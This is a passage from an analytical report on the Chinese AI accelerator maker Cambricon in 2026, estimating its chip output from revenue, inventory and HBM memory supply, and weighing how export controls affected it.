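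Wang and colleagues believe that some Chinese companies still obtain foreign HBM3 through intermediaries in third countries, but they do not say that Cambricon is one of them. They also expect the worldwide shortage to make Samsung, SK Hynix and the American maker Micron less willing to risk breaking the controls, because these companies can easily sell their HBM elsewhere. 观察者网 reports that Micron expects the memory market to stay tight beyond 2027.

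### Can CXMT replace foreign HBM?

CXMT makes large amounts of ordinary DRAM but has struggled with HBM. In June 2026 Wang and colleagues wrote that CXMT still could not supply HBM3 reliably in stacks of eight dies, and had even more trouble with twelve. They estimated that 35 percent of its HBM dies worked and that 70 percent survived stacking and packaging, for an overall yield of about 25 percent.

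Taller stacks are harder to make because a failure in one layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer succeeds or fails independently, a 70 percent yield for eight-layer stacks means that about 96 percent of layers succeed. At that rate, only about 59 percent of twelve-layer stacks would work. Wang and colleagues list cracked dies, warping, heat and poor bonds among the causes of failure.

CXMT also has a financial reason to favor ordinary DRAM, which earns it higher margins than HBM and yields more than three times as much memory per wafer. Wang and colleagues estimated that at the end of 2025 CXMT devoted only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month to HBM. They expected HBM's share to rise to nearly 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 55,000 a year later, partly because of government pressure. CXMT's prospectus for its share listing does not mention HBM.

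Wang and colleagues thought CXMT might skip HBM3 and concentrate on the faster HBM3E, which would be more competitive by 2027. CXMT has since begun making HBM3E in small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026), citing the same report, adds that CXMT plans a large expansion in 2027 and that Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head are testing the memory with their processors. These tests may not lead to orders, and Cambricon would still need CXMT to produce enough working stacks.

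*The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 25 November 2026) reported that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping what it called its own HBM but had not named the manufacturer. If Downing is right, Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 Huawei Ascend chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 may be too high.

Even under the more optimistic forecasts, Cambricon would get little HBM from CXMT in 2026. Patel and colleagues forecast 2 million stacks from CXMT. If Huawei takes 75 percent of them, as Epoch AI assumes, 500,000 would be left for everyone else, enough for about 62,000 chips with eight stacks each. Cambricon would have to share those stacks with Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, whose cloud business owns nearly 4 percent of CXMT.

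## Did Cambricon's planned increase in output happen?

Cambricon's sales doubled in the first nine months of 2026, but the company is unlikely to deliver the 500,000 accelerators that Bloomberg said it was planning for the year. Cambricon has not published a unit count for 2026, but its revenue and average prices from 2025 suggest roughly 230,000 to 280,000. Its inventory grew even faster than its sales, which could mean a larger increase in 2027 or a buildup of parts it cannot use.

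### The report and the denial

Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported on 4 December 2025 that Cambricon planned to make 500,000 accelerators. Up to 300,000 would be Siyuan 590s and 690s, leaving at least 200,000 lesser chips. Bloomberg wrote that the plan would more than triple Cambricon's output. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void*, the comparison was with a Goldman Sachs estimate of 142,000 chips for 2025.

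Goldman's estimate was too high. Cambricon reported making 127,673 chips and cards and selling 117,436. To reach 500,000, it would have had to almost quadruple production in a year.

Cambricon's shares rose late in the trading day on the news, though the investment bank Bernstein had also upgraded them that day. That evening the company issued what it called a "serious statement". According to Wallstreetcn's *Reports indicate that the production of AI chips is expected to double* (2025), the company said that media and online reports contained false information about its products, customers, supply and forecast capacity, and that it reserved the right to sue. Cambricon gave no figures, so its denial is consistent with a plan for 300,000 chips, 800,000 chips or no fixed plan.

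Cambricon often issues denials of this kind. On 14 August 2025 it dismissed online rumours about its orders, revenue, new products and supply chain as misleading. Two weeks later, after its share price had more than doubled in a month, it forecast 2025 revenue of 5 to 7 billion yuan. Actual revenue was 6.50 billion. In June 2026 Cambricon denied supplying internet companies in large volumes, although its annual report lists the internet sector among those using its products at scale. The December statement is therefore weak evidence against Bloomberg's figure.

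### Estimating the number of chips from revenue

Cambricon's 2025 revenue averages about 55,300 yuan for each chip or card it sold. Goldman's estimate of 142,000 units would make the average about 45,800 yuan, but the first figure is better because it uses the company's own count.

Cambricon's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 9.53 billion yuan, up 107 percent on a year earlier, according to 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026). At that pace, revenue for the full year would be 12.7 billion. The table compares this with Cambricon's own target of 13.5 billion yuan for 2026 and with the 16.9 billion forecast for the year that 张, 林 and 王 (2026) made in February for the brokerage Huatai Securities.

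| | At 55,300 yuan per chip | At 45,800 yuan per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from 500,000 chips | 27.7 billion yuan | 22.9 billion yuan |
| Chips at the nine-month pace | 230,000 | 278,000 |
| Chips at the company's target | 244,000 | 295,000 |
| Chips at Huatai's forecast | 305,000 | 369,000 |

To sell 500,000 chips at these average prices, Cambricon would need fourth-quarter revenue of 13 to 18 billion yuan. Its record third-quarter revenue was 3.53 billion yuan. Even Huatai's forecast, which now looks too optimistic, implied far fewer than 500,000 chips.

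The weak point in this calculation is the average price, which can change quickly. Cambricon sold roughly 39,000 chips and cards in 2024 at an average of about 30,000 yuan each. The average then rose by more than 80 percent in a year, presumably because the 590 replaced cheaper products. The 2026 pace would correspond to about 420,000 chips if the average fell back to the 2024 level, or about 184,000 if it rose by another 25 percent. A rise seems more likely because Reuters reported higher prices for the 690, and 590s and 690s make up a large share of the reported plan.

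Costs are another reason to doubt that sales reached 500,000 chips. At the nine-month revenue pace, that many chips would have brought in only about 25,400 yuan each, roughly what each unit cost Cambricon in 2025. *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges* (Li, 2026) reported that the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods sold, held near 55 percent in the first half of 2026. For Cambricon to have sold 500,000 chips at that margin, its average cost per unit would have had to fall by more than half while memory was becoming more expensive.

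Two smaller problems affect the averages. Cambricon's revenue includes complete servers, which makes each chip look more expensive. Its unit count includes small chips, which makes each chip look cheaper, but that product line brought in only 3.4 million yuan in 2025.

### Why did inventory grow so much?

Revenue excludes accelerators that Cambricon has made but not sold. Cambricon's inventory grew by 6.7 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026. If that increase had all been finished accelerators at their average 2025 cost, it would have been about 270,000 units, enough to bring production close to the reported plan.

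| Billion yuan | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 1.77 | 4.94 | 11.67 |
| Prepayments to suppliers | 0.77 | 0.74 | 3.04 |
| Notes payable (mostly bank-backed promises to pay suppliers later) | 0 | 0.35 | 4.97 |
| Other bills owed | 0.51 | 0.77 | 1.83 |

The inventory at the end of 2025 makes a hidden stock of that size unlikely. Raw materials made up 60 percent of it, and another 30 percent was with outside contractors for processing. Finished products were only 7 percent. Most of the increase in inventory during 2025 was in raw materials, which grew from 0.35 to 2.97 billion yuan.

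Most of the chips and cards Cambricon had in stock at the end of 2025 were probably small chips such as the 220, not data-centre accelerators. The annual report lists 857,057 units in stock, several times what Cambricon sold that year, but its finished products had a book value of only 353 million yuan, or about 410 yuan each. At that value, most of them must have been cheap or heavily written down.

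中国证券报 interpreted the growth in Cambricon's inventory and prepayments as an effort to secure supplies for future sales by locking in suppliers' capacity. Prepayments, which are money paid for goods not yet received, quadrupled in nine months. At the end of 2025, 94 percent of them had gone to a single unnamed supplier.

An earlier increase in inventory supports this interpretation. In the third quarter of 2025, Cambricon's inventory rose 39 percent to 3.73 billion yuan, while its revenue barely changed. The brokerage Zheshang Securities took this as a sign that supply was growing and expected sales to follow. Revenue rose 9 percent in the next quarter and 53 percent in the one after that.

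By September 2026, however, the inventory had grown much larger. At a gross margin of 55 percent, it would have covered about 22 months of sales at the third-quarter rate, compared with about 14 months a year earlier. A growing company whose orders can take a year to fill needs a large inventory, but some of this one may not have been ready to use. It may have included dies that still needed memory, for example.

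The third possibility is that Cambricon bought more than it can sell. Customers had paid it only 141 million yuan in advance by the end of September, down from 188 million in June, so their deposits covered very little of the stock. At a results briefing on 26 October, Cambricon's chairman, Chen Tianshi, was asked whether the purchases matched firm orders. *National Business Daily* quotes him as saying that the company plans its purchases based on both customer orders and demand forecasts. He did not say how much of the stock customers had already ordered.

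Chen disclosed that Cambricon had set aside 502 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026 for inventory that had lost value, compared with 134 million in all of 2025. He attributed this mainly to the ageing of the company's strategic stock of raw materials.

Cambricon writes materials down when the expected price of the finished product, less the cost of completing and selling it, no longer covers what the materials cost. Current accelerators sell for more than twice their cost, so materials for them should rarely fail this test. The written-down materials are more likely to be for older products, or parts that Cambricon no longer expects to use. The write-down is about 4 percent of the inventory, so it does not show that most of the stock is unsellable.

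Suppliers and banks financed much of the build-up. Cambricon's notes and other bills owed rose by 5.7 billion yuan in nine months, almost as much as its inventory did. It will have to pay these bills even if the materials never become chips. The purchases also used cash. In the third quarter Cambricon made a record profit of 1.40 billion yuan, but its operations used 84 million yuan more cash than they brought in, according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026).

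In October 2025 Cambricon sold 3.3 million new shares at 1,195.02 yuan each, raising 3.99 billion yuan, or 3.95 billion after costs, according to its *2025年度向特定对象发行A股股票上市公告书* (2025). The company said it would mainly use the money to develop a series of chips for different kinds of large AI models, and software to go with them. It did not raise the money specifically to buy materials, though the sale may have left more of its other cash free for these purchases. The share sale is therefore evidence of plans for future chips, not of higher output in 2026.

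### The Siyuan 690 and the targets for 2027

The reported plan depended partly on the 690, which was not ready when Bloomberg's article appeared. In December 2025 TrendForce wrote that the chip was still in testing and that large-scale production might slip to the second half of 2026. By September 2026 Cambricon had not formally launched it.

In October, investors asked Chen about the 690's production and sales, and about large technology companies' progress in adopting the 6-series chips. He gave no shipment figures or dates and referred them to the company's announcements. At the half-year results briefing in August, he had said that Cambricon's sixth-generation processor architecture was still in development. He did not link that architecture to the 690, and the similar numbering does not prove a connection.

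Cambricon has not formally launched the 690, but it may be selling the chip without announcing it, as it appears to have done with the 590. The list of data-centre products in its 2025 annual report ends with the 370 and omits the 590, although analysts credit the 590 with most of the company's recent growth.

Investors also asked Chen about a rumour that Cambricon would ship more than a million chips in 2027, and whether the company had ever mentioned this figure to institutions or other investors. Chen said it had not, but he did not say whether the figure was wrong.

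Cambricon's own revenue targets are more informative. To reach 13.5 billion yuan in 2026, it needs revenue of 3.97 billion in the fourth quarter, about 13 percent more than in the third. Revenue grew 7.8 percent in the second quarter and 13.5 percent in the third, so the target is achievable. Chen noted the faster growth but did not predict whether Cambricon would meet the target.

The target is probably a condition of the staff share scheme in Cambricon's *2026年限制性股票激励计划（草案）摘要公告* (2026), which the company published in late July and which was planned to include 945 people, or 85 percent of its employees. If so, the target is a minimum that Cambricon set when it already knew roughly how the first half had gone. At 2025 prices, that minimum corresponds to about half the number of chips in Bloomberg's report.

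Cambricon is targeting at least 100 billion yuan in total revenue for 2026 to 2028, according to Yicai Global. If revenue is 13.5 billion in 2026, it must average about 43 billion a year in 2027 and 2028 to meet the target. At the average revenue per chip used above, that is roughly 780,000 to 950,000 chips a year, close to the rumoured million. Cambricon would need to sell fewer chips if the 690 sells for much more than the 590.

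### Did the controls hurt Cambricon or help it?

Cambricon's results show that export controls made it harder for the company to get chips manufactured, but also kept Nvidia from competing freely for Cambricon's customers.

Zheshang Securities argued in October 2025 that growth in supply was the main influence on Cambricon's results, because large Chinese technology companies were still increasing their spending. The stable gross margin fits this view, since Cambricon would probably have had to cut prices if it had made more chips than customers wanted. The reported increases in the 690's price also suggest that demand exceeded supply. With access to TSMC and foreign memory, Cambricon could probably have sold more chips to the same customers.

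But those customers might not have wanted Cambricon's chips if Nvidia had been able to sell freely in China. Nvidia dominated the Chinese market in 2022, when Cambricon could still use TSMC. Cambricon lost 848 million yuan in 2023 and 452 million in 2024, then made its first annual profit, of 2.06 billion, in 2025. Customers outside mainland China accounted for only 67,000 yuan of its revenue that year, so almost all its sales were in the market where US controls and Chinese policy restrict Nvidia.

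Four of Cambricon's five largest customers in 2025 were new that year, and they accounted for 70 percent of revenue. Tom's Hardware reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accounted for more than half of Cambricon's orders, and that Chinese officials had spent months urging large buyers to rely less on Nvidia. The ByteDance figure is hard to reconcile with the annual report, in which the largest customer accounts for 26 percent of revenue. ByteDance may buy some of its chips through server makers, or the figure may include orders that Cambricon had not yet delivered.

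Other Chinese chip designers also grew quickly. 中国证券报 reported that MetaX expected its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 to rise by 106 to 151 percent and expected to turn a loss into a profit. Cambricon's growth over the same period was at the bottom of that range. This points to strong demand for Chinese accelerators in general, not only for Cambricon's.

The protection also comes from Beijing. President Trump approved exports of Nvidia's H200 accelerator to China in December 2025, shortly after the Bloomberg report. TrendForce still expected Chinese suppliers to take nearly 90 percent of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026, and said the Chinese government was encouraging buyers to use domestic chips. Looser US controls on Nvidia would therefore hurt Cambricon only to the extent that Beijing let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips.

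Scarce supply and protected demand also explain how Cambricon can be so profitable with such a low reported yield. Its customers pay enough to cover the dies that fail and still leave a gross margin of 55 percent. That margin would be much harder to sustain if customers could freely buy faster chips from Nvidia.
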